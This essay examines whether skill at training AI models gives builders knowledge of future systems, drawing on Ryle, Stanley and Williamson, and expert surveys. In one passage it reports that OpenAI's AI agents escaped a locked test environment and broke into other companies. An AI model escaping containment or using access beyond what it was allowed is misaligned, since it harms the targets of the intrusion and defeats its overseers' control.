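# Knowing how and knowing that: whether skill at training AI models yields knowledge of future systems

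## The question and the terms it needs

Ordinary speech and most introductions to philosophy distinguish knowing how to do something, such as play the piano, from knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy. The distinction now matters in practice in artificial intelligence (AI), because journalists, legislators and the public often ask the people who build AI models what later models will be like. The builders have a rare skill in training large models successfully, but it is disputed whether that skill also gives them knowledge of systems that nobody has built yet.

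In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer is overseeing the training of a language model, a program that produces text. The loss, a measure of the model's error, has fallen steadily for two weeks. Then it jumps. She stops the training, loads a copy of the model saved before the jump, lowers a setting called the learning rate and starts again. The loss starts falling again, and the training finishes. A month later, a journalist asks her what AI models will be able to do in five years.

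### What the engineer did

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training run is one complete process of adjusting them on data. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, and the training program looks up which token really did come next. The loss is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one:

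L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a correct token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. A lower loss therefore means better prediction of text. The formula has no term for drafting a contract or finding a bug in a program, the kinds of tasks the journalist wants to hear about.

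After each batch of text the training program works out in which direction a small change of the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and moves them one step that way. In its simplest form, with θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate, the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the trainers choose instead of letting the data determine it; the number of parameters and the size of a batch are others. Too large a step can overshoot and send the loss up, and too small a step wastes computing time. Lowering the rate after a jump was therefore a reasonable thing to try.

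She went back to an earlier copy and lowered the rate at the same time, and the restart may also have changed the order of the data. The run recovered, but she does not know which of these changes was responsible, and she does not need to know in order to finish the run.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the trainers watch the loss described above. In post-training, developers adjust the same model by giving it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly, or setting it tasks whose results a program can check. Much of what a user notices, such as whether the model follows instructions or keeps going through a long piece of work, depends on this later stage. Someone skilled at one stage may not be skilled at the other. The engineer repaired a pre-training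 run, while the journalist is asking what people will be able to do with finished products.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lists three kinds of knowledge that students learn to distinguish in introductory classes. We know our mothers and our friends by acquaintance. We know facts, such as that Ithaca is in New York State. And we know how to do things, such as make a pie, walk or speak, which is called know-how. Knowledge of facts is also called propositional knowledge, because its object is a proposition, something true or false that a that-clause can state. Acquaintance plays little part in what follows.

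Under the ordinary distinction, the engineer has both kinds of knowledge. She knows that the loss rose on a certain day, that she lowered the learning rate and that the loss then fell. She also knows how to rescue a failing run. A colleague would check her knowledge of the facts by reading her log, and her know-how by giving her another failing run and seeing whether she could rescue it. He might think her excellent at the work even if she explained it poorly.

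A forecast is a proposition, and supporting it requires other propositions. Some of these must be general, because they have to connect what people have observed with what they have not observed yet. An engineer could support a forecast with "Models trained in way X develop ability Y", if it were true and she knew it. The statement "She knows how to rescue a training run" describes her and contains no premise about future models. Anyone who trusts her forecast has the difficult task of finding the premises and showing that she got them from her skill.

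Philosophers disagree about what know-how consists of. Intellectualists hold that it amounts to knowledge of facts. Gilbert Ryle attacked this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and his opposing view, anti-intellectualism, was long the standard one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revival of the debate over the past twenty years. If the intellectualists are right, the engineer's skill consists of knowledge she can reason from, though it might concern only her own actions. If the anti-intellectualists are right, she could be fully skilled and still have no premise that an attentive reader of her log lacks.

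Practitioners, meaning the people who design, run or repair the training of AI models, have a good deal of both kinds of knowledge. They read papers, run controlled experiments and remember the results, so they know many general truths about AI. The question is what their skill adds to those truths, many of which an outsider could learn by reading.

### Three ranges of forecast

The journalist's question sets a date, "in five years", but it is more useful to judge the engineer's answer by how far the system is from anything she has worked on. A practitioner's *familiar regime* is the range of model sizes, data, methods and uses in which she has acted and seen the results. Forecasts fall into three ranges according to their distance from this regime.

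*The next run of a known recipe* is one in which the team trains another model with the same design, the same kind of data and the same methods, and makes no bigger changes than it has made before. For example, the engineer might forecast that the next run, at the lowered learning rate, will pass the point of the earlier jump without trouble. Almost everything that affects the outcome lies inside the familiar regime, and she will find out within weeks whether she was right.

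Developers build *the next generation of models* with broadly the same methods but more computing power, data or post-training, so some of what the models do will lie outside anything the developers have seen. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, when the survey took place, models could write short programs, and one of the tasks it covered was coding an entire payment-processing site from scratch. The combined answers gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028, though that date was more than one generation of models away. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so the respondents were estimating, in part, what people like themselves would know how to do.

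*Systems of a new kind* differ from everything in the familiar regime in how they work or how people use them. Grace and colleagues also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The definition describes the system only by its results and does not specify a design, training method or quantity of data. A practitioner's experience is with those things, so to use it she would first have to guess how people will build such a system.

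The ranges have no sharp borders and are not defined by dates. A new kind of system could appear next year, and in five years some team will probably still be using a recipe that is already old today. The journalist may therefore be asking about new kinds of system while the engineer, in good faith, bases her answer on the last few runs. If she then predicts the next run correctly, an observer learns something about her forecasting, but not in the range the journalist asked about.

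### The builder's inference

The step from skill to foresight is seldom set out in full. Written down, it is short:

1. Builders can make these systems work.
2. People who can make a kind of system work know what systems of that kind will become.
3. So builders know what these systems will become.

Few people would dispute that builders can make the systems work. The argument rests on the general claim about people who can make a kind of system work, which has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a builder knows what future systems will be like. On the weak reading, her forecast deserves more weight than that of someone who has the same information but has never trained a model. The weak reading is more plausible, and it is still enough to matter in a public debate.

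Such a debate broke out in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent several years at OpenAI, resigned from the rival company Anthropic. He claimed that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, agreed, and TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes his remark that more senior employees tend to be more worried. This may well be an accurate report of what colleagues think. A listener makes the builder's inference by taking the belief as evidence for its own truth because of who holds it. The writer Andrew Doyle comes close to this when he warns readers not to dismiss the alarm as doom-mongering, since many of the warnings come from people with formidable credentials. He contrasts them with Guy McPherson, who predicted that there would be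 no humans left on Earth by 2026. But McPherson, as Doyle notes, was a professor of ecology, so he had credentials too. If the AI researchers deserve more trust, it must be for some other reason, and the obvious candidate is their practical command of the systems.

Marks's remark about seniority is weaker evidence than it sounds, for a similar reason. Senior staff usually have more experience training models, but they also tend to see more internal results and have more say in the company's plans. We can't tell from a correlation between rank and worry which of these causes the worry.

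*The Washington Post* rejected the inference. In an editorial summarised in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, the newspaper denied that those who work most closely with AI have "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become." (The Week adds that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025.) The newspaper may be right about systems of a new kind, but the fact that they do not yet exist cannot be the whole reason. The engineer can say a good deal about the model her next run will produce, which does not exist yet either. The obstacle to her knowledge would have to be a system's distance from the familiar regime, which is a matter of degree.

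Grace and colleagues take a position between these two. They hold that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and its history. But their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and might know little about the non-technical influences on AI's development.

People who build AI models often claim less knowledge of future systems than their admirers credit them with. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the United States government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. The signatories say it is hard to predict exactly how much automating AI research would speed up progress, but they also see a real risk that capabilities will outrun human understanding and control (the blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee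 Open Letter*). These two claims are compatible, because a person can have grounds for thinking an outcome possible without being able to say how likely it is or when it would come. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, went further in a recorded testimonial and called it "anybody's guess" whether the result will be cured diseases, lost jobs or everyone's death.

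Much of the public quarrel has been about whether AI's builders sincerely hold the fears they voice. Coxon insisted that the fears were not a marketing stunt, whereas the science writer Philip Ball maintains, according to the summary of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry itself has imposed the tale of AI destroying humanity. If Coxon is right, the builders' sincerity removes one reason to distrust them, but it is not a reason to believe them, because sincere builders can be as mistaken as anyone else.

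### Other reasons to listen to builders

People have at least three further reasons to pay attention to what builders predict, and each can hold even if the builder's inference fails.

Builders see results before the public does. According to The Standard, OpenAI released a new model and said in the same month that it had held back a more powerful one. Employees who had seen the unreleased model's test results knew things about the next generation that outsiders could only guess at. This advantage, whatever its size in general, comes from access. An accountant with permission to read the results would share it, and outsiders would catch up once the company published them. A forecast rests on access if it would lose its authority once everyone had the same documents.

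Some builders also decide what gets built. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. When people in such posts say that their company will attempt a certain kind of system, they are announcing a plan, just as a minister can announce where a new railway will run without knowing how to lay track. Such plans are good evidence of what a company will try, but much poorer evidence of how the result will behave. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His authority to stop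 the training had not given him control over what the agents did.

Finally, some builders may forecast well for reasons unrelated to building, such as thinking carefully about probabilities or following trends that anyone could follow. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues from track record alone. He contrasts experts who sound reasonable and have been wrong for a decade with experts who sound absurd and have been right. If he describes the two groups accurately, that is a reason to listen to the people with the better record, but it would apply equally to a historian or an investor who had been right as often. A good record supports the builder's inference only if it is better than that of non-builders who had the same information, and better because of skill at training models.

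## Ryle's argument that knowing how is not knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Ryle (1945) attacked a common account of what makes an action intelligent. On that account, a practical act counts as "clever" or "careful" only because the agent considers a suitable proposition, usually a rule or maxim, and then carries it out. A chef would silently recite a recipe and then cook. The engineer who rescued the failing training run would first have told herself "after a jump in the loss, go back to an earlier copy and lower the learning rate". The intelligence of the rescue would lie entirely in that silent sentence, not in what she then did at the keyboard.

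Ryle called this account the "intellectualist legend", and four years later, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he set out his alternative at length. Someone who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain way, not two things in succession. A clown trips and tumbles much as a clumsy man does, but he does it on purpose, after rehearsal and at the right moment. The spectators admire the tumbling itself. No camera could record the clown's skill separately from the tumbling, because a skill is a disposition and not an event. Brittleness is a disposition of the simplest kind. Glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

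Ryle also observed that witty people cannot state the rules by which they make jokes, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of inference. An intellectualist can answer that such people know their rules implicitly. Ryle thought this answer useless, because his main objections would hold even if people silently recited the rules every time they acted.

### The regress

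Considering a proposition is itself something people can do well or badly. A man about to swim out to save someone from drowning would be thinking foolishly if he called to mind a cooking recipe. If an act could be intelligent only because an intelligent act of considering came before it, that act of considering would need another before it, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

Philosophers disagree about how to state this argument exactly. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the contemplation argument has three premises:

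1. Whoever does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate that proposition.

When the engineer lowers the learning rate, she uses her knowledge of how to do so. If that knowledge consists in knowing a proposition, she has to contemplate the proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate. That knowledge would consist in knowing a second proposition, which she must contemplate too, and so on without end. Since people do act, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the intellectualist premise that know-how consists in knowing propositions.

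Carl Ginet rejected the premise that acting on knowledge of a fact requires contemplating it. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, but she does so automatically, without putting the proposition to herself in words or in thought. In a passage that appears in the paper *Skill*, Jason Stanley adds the case of a baseball fielder who raises his glove automatically as the ball comes. If this showed that his knowing how to catch is not knowledge of a fact, it would show the same about his knowing *when* to raise the glove, and few people would accept that.

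The premise about action is also too broad. A clumsy man who falls over, unlike the clown, is not using knowledge of how to tumble. Stanley and Timothy Williamson, following Ginet, therefore restrict the premise to intentional actions. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but even if she contemplates that fact, she need not do so intentionally. If she does not, contemplating it requires no know-how, and the regress stops after one step. Alva Noë objects that she might contemplate it intentionally but unconsciously. That is possible, but the regress requires intentional contemplation every time anyone uses any knowledge, and there seems to be little reason to believe that this happens.

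A second version, the employment argument, does not rely on contemplation. It assumes that a person who uses her knowledge of a proposition also uses her knowledge of how to use it, and that these are two distinct states. This version is closer to Ryle's own point that knowing how to apply truths cannot consist in knowing further truths that link them to the case. If all know-how is knowledge of propositions, the engineer who applies the rule about jumps must know a second proposition about applying it, a third about applying the second, and so on.

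Intellectualists reply that using a piece of knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action, and so may require no know-how. They add that if every use of a known fact is an action that needs know-how, then every use of know-how seems to be one too, which would give Ryle a regress as well. Ryle could answer that know-how is a disposition, which simply shows itself when the occasion arises, but intellectualists can say the same about knowledge of facts. In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath judges the employment argument to be the most basic and plausible form of the regress, but holds that it still fails.

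A later, third version of the argument concerns intelligent performance instead of intentional action. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing does not remember on purpose, but her remembering is still intelligent. Suppose that every intelligent performance, intentional or not, manifests know-how. Then recalling the right maxim at the right moment also manifests know-how. If that know-how is again knowledge of a proposition, the agent must use this proposition intelligently too, which requires further know-how, and so on. This regress requires no assumption about intentions.

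The intellectualist can distinguish two senses of "manifest". A tree's rings manifest its age in the sense that they are evidence of it, but the age does not guide them. Likewise, the driver's remembering might be evidence of her know-how without being guided by it, in which case no further proposition is needed. *Problems with Intellectualism* nevertheless argues that an appeal to automatic mechanisms cannot both end the regress and give an adequate account of skilled action. In the engineer's case, a mechanism that called up the rule about jumps whenever the loss rose would sometimes do so when the cause was a faulty data file. A mechanism that called up the right rule each time would be doing what the intellectualist set out to explain. The intellectualist can fairly reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that Ryle's stop at dispositions.

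So the regress refutes the view that intelligent action always needs a prior act of intelligent consideration, but not the view that a skilled person's knowledge of facts guides her without her considering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars believe Ryle meant to refute only the first view. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, goes further and objects that much of the recent debate misses his target. She argues that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense, whereas in ordinary English they are often interchangeable. For example, her puppy has learned to sit on command, and it makes no difference whether she says he knows how to sit or knows that he should.

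Ryle took one more regress from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still does not see. The teacher then adds that the conclusion follows from the premises together with the first addition, but this does not help either. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference, and that knowing more truths cannot replace that ability. One reply is that a pupil who really understood "if" would be disposed to draw the conclusion, so this pupil has not understood the premises. This reply relies on a disputed theory of meaning. Even if it is right, it makes the ability to infer part of understanding a proposition, which is much of what Ryle wanted to show.

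### The stupid chess player

Ryle's other famous argument does not rely on a regress. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Ryle claims that nobody could have made the opponent a clever player just by telling him truths.

An intellectualist may object that the opponent has learned the maxims by rote and does not really know them, and that he would make the right move if he attended to the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle answers that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does think of it by luck, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. In *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, Bengson and Moffett (2011) make the general point that if two people could grasp exactly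 the same propositions while only one of them knew how to play, the propositions people grasp would not determine who has know-how.

The argument depends on whether two such people are possible. Intellectualists doubt it, because the clever player may know something that nobody can put into a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a learner at a swimming pool. Her instructor points to a swimmer and tells her, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She believes it but still does not know how to swim. Stanley suggests that the word "could" is misleading here, because she has learned only how she could swim after training, whereas know-how requires knowing how she can swim in her present physical state. But suppose that Mary, an able swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, and someone shows her a film of herself swimming the day before. She now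 knows that this is how she can swim in her present state, and she still does not know how. The more common reply is therefore that a skilled person knows the fact under a practical mode of presentation, an action-guiding way of grasping it that pointing does not convey. This reply succeeds only if someone can explain that way of grasping a fact without assuming the know-how it is supposed to explain. It also concedes that another person could read every sentence in the engineer's log, believe them all, and still lack her skill.

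### Learning by degrees

Ryle also argued that people learn facts and skills differently. A boy can know some of the counties of England and not others, but he cannot partly know that Sussex is an English county. A chess player, however, may know how to play a little, fairly well or very well, and even a champion has more to learn. It makes sense to ask at what moment someone was told a fact, but not at what moment he acquired a skill.

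We speak of degrees of know-how but not of degrees of knowing a fact, and Ryle explains this by saying that skills grow gradually through practice. Carlotta Pavese accepts the observation about how we speak but denies that it counts against intellectualism. We also speak of knowing in part who came to a party, which means knowing some of the facts that make up the full answer. One person can know a better answer to such a question than another. Similarly, someone who partly knows how to swim might know part of the answer to the question of how to swim, and a better swimmer might know a better answer.

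Pavese's reply accounts well for the way people talk. To explain slow learning, she has to add that the answer is a practical one, which a learner masters gradually through practice. Her reply therefore depends on whether the notion of a practical way of grasping a fact is sound. But gradual learning does not by itself show that people are learning something other than facts. The engineer may have improved at her job over several years partly by learning a few hundred facts about training runs, one at a time.

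### Habit and intelligent capacity

Ryle held that skill is not knowledge of propositions, but he thought it was nearly the opposite of blind routine. People acquire habits by drill and skills by training. A circus seal can perform its tricks perfectly after drill, and a recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he could do it in his sleep. But nobody expects him to read a map in his sleep. To teach him map reading, an instructor has to train him by criticism and example, so that he learns what a mistake is and how to correct one.

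Ryle distinguishes skill from pure habit, in which each performance copies the last one. A skilled person learns from each performance and adjusts the next. Ryle describes a mountaineer crossing ice-covered rocks in a high wind in the dark. He watches his steps, tests his footing, avoids repeating a mistake and keeps any new trick that works, so he is teaching himself how to walk in such conditions as he walks. Similarly, a careful driver is prepared for a runaway donkey even though he has not foreseen one. We decide whether a soldier's bull's-eye was luck or marksmanship by asking whether he could come near it again if the wind strengthened, the range altered or the target moved.

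Bengson and Moffett say Ryle understood know-how as a disposition that comes from training, remains open to further training and shows itself in many kinds of act. It therefore extends to some new cases. If the engineer could only repeat the same fix in the same circumstances, Ryle would hardly call her skilled. She should be able to cope with a jump in the loss that looks unlike any she has seen, and to notice quickly if her remedy is failing. But Ryle's new cases are all close to old ones. The soldier has to deal with a stronger wind or a moving target, but he is still firing a rifle. Ryle does not say how far a skill extends to new cases, and his account gives no way to work it out in advance.

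### What Ryle's view implies for prediction

Some predictions are exercises of know-how. Ryle points out that a person who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge not only when she ties one, but also when she teaches a pupil, works out what error produced a bad knot, or predicts the result of a mistake she has just seen. Similarly, an engineer who sees a colleague set the learning rate too high and expects trouble within the hour is using the same skill she would use to fix it. Practitioners' predictions about the next run of a known recipe therefore deserve to be taken seriously. It is not obvious that the same skill helps them predict what AI models will be able to do in five years, since that forecast is not about a mistake in a procedure they have mastered.

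A longer forecast needs general premises, and Ryle gave two reasons why know-how does not consist of knowing these. First, someone could accept any number of generalisations about which steps tend to produce which results in cooking, and even teach them well, but still be a poor cook, while a clever cook might never have considered one. Second, people can generalise from experience well or badly, so doing it soundly requires know-how of its own.

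The case of the clever cook shows only that someone could be skilled without having considered any generalisations. Ryle did not believe that skilled people usually lack them. He wrote in 1949 that a man who knew little medical science could not be a good surgeon, and that a surgeon must have learned a great many truths from teachers or from his own observations. He denied only that knowing these truths was the same as being good at surgery. By the same reasoning, the engineer may well have learned true generalisations about how models change as they grow, some of them from her own runs, but her skill doesn't prove that she has.

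His second answer raises a different doubt. A good cook can still generalise rashly about cooking. Similarly, the engineer's work has trained her to make runs succeed, but it may not have trained her to judge how far her experience supports conclusions about a different kind of system.

A listener also can't judge the engineer's skill by how well she talks. Ryle thought that giving advice takes at least three abilities beyond knowing how to act: to abstract, to express and to impress. So a mediocre engineer may speak fluently, while an excellent one may give the journalist a halting answer even though she knows a lot that is relevant. In the 1945 address, Ryle even claimed that experts in fields such as mathematics and tactics can only show what they know, not tell it. That is hard to reconcile with the example of the surgeon, who could surely tell us many of the truths he has learned. The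 journalist should therefore ask the engineer which general claims her forecast rests on, and which runs or experiments led her to believe them.

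## Stanley and Williamson's reply that knowing how is knowing a fact

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson tried to show that know-how is knowledge of facts, beginning with the grammar of ordinary English sentences such as "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". They needed an argument of their own because finding gaps in Ryle's arguments does not establish that view.

### The argument from grammar

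Stanley and Williamson treat "how to ride a bicycle" as a question inside a longer sentence, like "where to see a film" in "Sam knows where to see a film". Both phrases can also follow "wonder", which takes a question as its object.

The next step is that someone who knows the answer to a question knows a proposition. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, gives the example of Sam, who knows where to see a film by knowing that the Music Box Theater is a place to see one. One such answer is enough, so Sam does not have to know every cinema in town. If "how" works as "where" does, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows a proposition that answers the question of how she could ride one. In general:

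S knows how to F if and only if there is some relevant way w such that S knows that w is a way for S to F.

The conversation settles which ways are relevant. In symbols, with K for "S knows that", the condition is

∃w K(w is a way for S to F)

and the order matters. A new employee may know that there is some way or other for her to train a large model, since her colleagues all learned to do it. That is only K ∃w(w is a way for S to F). To know how, she must know of a particular way that it is one.

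The infinitive in "how to ride" doesn't specify who is to do the riding, or whether the question is about what that person could do or ought to do. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" can therefore mean that she knows how she could ride one, how she ought to, how one could, or how one ought to. Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how concerns the first reading, how she herself could ride one.

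Suppose the engineer knows how to train her present model without divergence, that is, without the loss climbing and failing to come back down. By the schema, there is a way w of which she knows:

w is a way for me to train this model without divergence.

The letter w stands for a way of training the model that she may be able to identify only by pointing. She trains it "like that", with these settings, and lowers the learning rate by about this much when the curve starts to look like this. "This model" also depends on pointing, and refers to the one on her machines. The word "me" matters because she could know that the longest-serving engineer in the building has a way to do it without realising that she is that engineer. The phrase "is a way for me to" describes what she could do, not what she will or ought to do, so the proposition could be true even if the company cancelled the run. The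 proposition concerns her, one model and one way of training it, and whether it supports a conclusion about any later model is a separate question.

She might be unable to put any of this into words that a stranger could follow, but Stanley and Williamson do not think that counts against their view. In *Skill*, they accept that nobody can explain how to swim, or where to move a racket to return a serve, without words like "this" and "there", but they hold that the content of such knowledge is still a proposition.

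Animals are a harder case for this view. Many people would say that a dog knows how to catch a Frisbee but would hesitate to say that it knows propositions. Stanley answers as he did about the fielder's glove, by saying that Pip, the dog in his example, also knows when to leap and where to find his bone. That is right, but an opponent could equally conclude that Pip's knowledge of when to leap is not propositional either.

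Bengson and Moffett dispute that "how to swim" is a question. They take it to stand for a thing, a way of swimming, which a person can know or understand much as she can know Rome. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, objects that this reading does not suit the verb "learn". "Marco knows the capital of Italy" can mean that he is familiar with Rome, but "I learned the capital of Italy" can only mean that I found out which city it is. Yet people do learn how to swim. Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How*, likewise concludes from standard linguistic tests that "how to" phrases can be read as questions but not as names of things. The case for treating "how to" phrases as questions is therefore fairly strong in English.

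### Languages without the "how"

The French "Marie sait nager" and the Italian "Maria sa nuotare" both literally mean "Mary knows to swim", with no word for "how". Ian Rumfitt and others have argued from such sentences that English "knows how to" covers two states, one of which is not knowledge of the answer to a question. Stanley replied that the French and Italian sentences contain a silent "how". Barbara Abbott and Andreas Ditter pointed out that this reply does not work for Russian, because the verb *umet'* never takes a question or a that-clause. Ditter adds that a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows (*znaet*) how to play the piano but does not know how (*umeet*) to play it.

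Pavese thinks the different readings of "how to" can explain this. John knows how one could play the piano but not how he himself could, and the Russian speaker signals the change of meaning by changing the verb. Pavese also notes that Italian speakers have to use the question form for some kinds of know-how, such as knowing how to treat one's colleagues ("sa come trattare i suoi colleghi"). Unless Italians have no way of ascribing this know-how, the question form must be able to ascribe it.

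She then gives an argument from translation. If "Marie sait nager" and "Marie knows how to swim" are correct translations of each other, they are true in the same circumstances. So if the English sentence is true only when Marie knows a certain proposition, the French sentence is too, whatever its grammar. But a Russian philosopher could start from Russian instead. If the best account of *umet'* made it a verb of ability, then by the same reasoning the English sentence would report an ability too. The argument doesn't settle which language to start from. The evidence from other languages doesn't refute Stanley and Williamson, but it makes settling the nature of know-how by studying English risky.

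Pavese holds that the best case for intellectualism is not linguistic. She begins with an example from David Carr. Someone might be able to make arm movements that happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. If he can't identify the movements as the poem, he doesn't know how to perform it in semaphore, although in a sense he is able to. Pavese's own example is Miriam, blind from birth and brilliant with numbers, who learns an algebraic version of the rules of chess without having heard of the game. She gains her sight, sees a chessboard and finds two ways of applying the rules to the pieces, one of which swaps the king and the queen. Until someone tells her which of the two is chess, she can't intentionally play it, because she doesn't know that fact.

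These examples make it plausible that know-how requires some knowledge, or at least some belief, about what one is doing, but they do not show that know-how consists of nothing else. Ryle could accept both examples, since he thought that a surgeon must have learned many truths.

### Grasping a fact in a practical way

The schema as it stands makes know-how too easy to acquire. The learner at the pool whose instructor pointed out a swimmer knows of a way for her to swim, but she would still sink. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives a similar example of a football player who can know that he should kick the ball in such-and-such a way and still not know how to score. A journalist who watched the engineer rescue the run could likewise learn, by pointing to what she did, that this is a way to do it.

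Stanley and Williamson's solution relies on an older idea in the philosophy of language, that a person can grasp the same proposition in different ways. For example, John looks into a mirror, thinking it is a window, and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning but not that *his own* are. Since he is that man, it is natural to say that there is only one proposition, which he grasps by pointing but not in the first person. The difference matters in practice, because John will do nothing about his own trousers until he grasps the proposition in the first person.

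In Stanley and Williamson's example, Hannah watches John ride a bicycle and knows that his way of riding is a way for her to ride one. Once she has learned to ride, she knows the same proposition under what they call a practical mode of presentation. On their full analysis, to know how to F, S must know, under a practical mode of presentation, that w is a way for S to F. Cath points out in *Knowing How Without Knowing That* that the practical mode must belong to the knowledge itself. It would not be enough for Hannah to know the proposition by pointing to John's riding while she merely imagined it, or hoped it was true, in a practical way.

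Critics doubted that practical modes of presentation exist. According to Rusu, the most notable challenge came from Stephen Schiffer in 2002, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who found the notion obscure or question-begging. In *Against intellectualism* (2005), Noë claimed that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. He objected in particular to the comparison with John. Everyone has reason to think that John's two thoughts have the same content, but only someone who already accepts intellectualism will think that a person who knows how to cycle and a person who can point to a way of cycling know the same sort of proposition. Anyone else will take the difference between them as evidence that know-how is not knowledge of a proposition.

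Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, defends Stanley and Williamson on this point. He says their linguistic argument is an independent reason for thinking that know-how is knowledge of such a proposition, and that Noë neither rejects one of its premises nor finds an invalid step. But Glick complains that nobody has explained what is practical about the practical mode. A carpenter can think of hammering as doing *this*, and an onlooker as doing *that*, but it is unclear what distinguishes the two thoughts apart from where each person is standing. The carpenter's feeling of his arm moving can't be the difference, because people also know how to solve puzzles and do sums, which involve no bodily movement, and some people have learned to move without any such feeling. Knowing what hammering is like can't be the difference either, because someone who learned to wiggle his ears as a boy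 may have forgotten what it felt like and still know how to do it. The engineer's work makes the problem plain, because hardly any of it depends on bodily feeling, and she and the journalist see the same curve on the same screen.

Even if the carpenter has a special thought, Glick continues, he may have it *because* he knows how to use a hammer. Stanley and Williamson need the reverse, that he knows how partly because he has the thought. John Koethe had raised a related suspicion, that the practical mode of presentation relies on know-how while calling it something else. A follower of Ryle can simply say that the learner at the pool does not know how to swim because she is not able to. If all we can say about the practical mode is that people who are able to swim have it and others lack it, the intellectualist is relying on Ryle's explanation.

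Pavese has given the most definite answer to the charge of obscurity. She proposes that a practical way of thinking of a task, which she calls a practical sense, is like a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a given system can execute and the ways that system can combine them. A person thinks of a task practically if she represents it through instructions she can carry out. The engineer's instructions might be to stop the run, load the last good copy, halve the learning rate and restart, each of which she can already do. The journalist could memorise the same four instructions, but "load the last good copy" is not an operation he can perform, so he does not represent the task practically. He would need a longer program that broke the task into operations he can perform, such as typing a given line and pressing a key.

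This explains well how two people can believe the same sentences while only one of them knows how to act on them. It also confirms part of Koethe's suspicion, since practical senses presuppose that the agent can already perform the basic operations. An intellectualist can reply that these are mere abilities, like being able to bend a finger, and that know-how begins when someone combines them. In the engineer's case, though, the hard part is seeing that this jump calls for the four operations and another does not, rather than performing them. If her program contains the instruction "check whether the jump comes from bad data", either she can simply perform that operation, in which case much of her skill lies in an ability that the program does not analyse, or the instruction needs a program of its own.

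### The ski instructor

Pavese's proposal also makes know-how depend on ability, a dependence Stanley and Williamson had denied. They mentioned a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt but cannot perform it. In Bengson and Moffett's later, fuller version, Pat has taught ski stunts for twenty years and is the best teacher available. Some of his pupils have competed in the Olympic Games, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. When Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright put the case to 190 people, 81% said that Pat knew how to do the stunts but was unable to do them.

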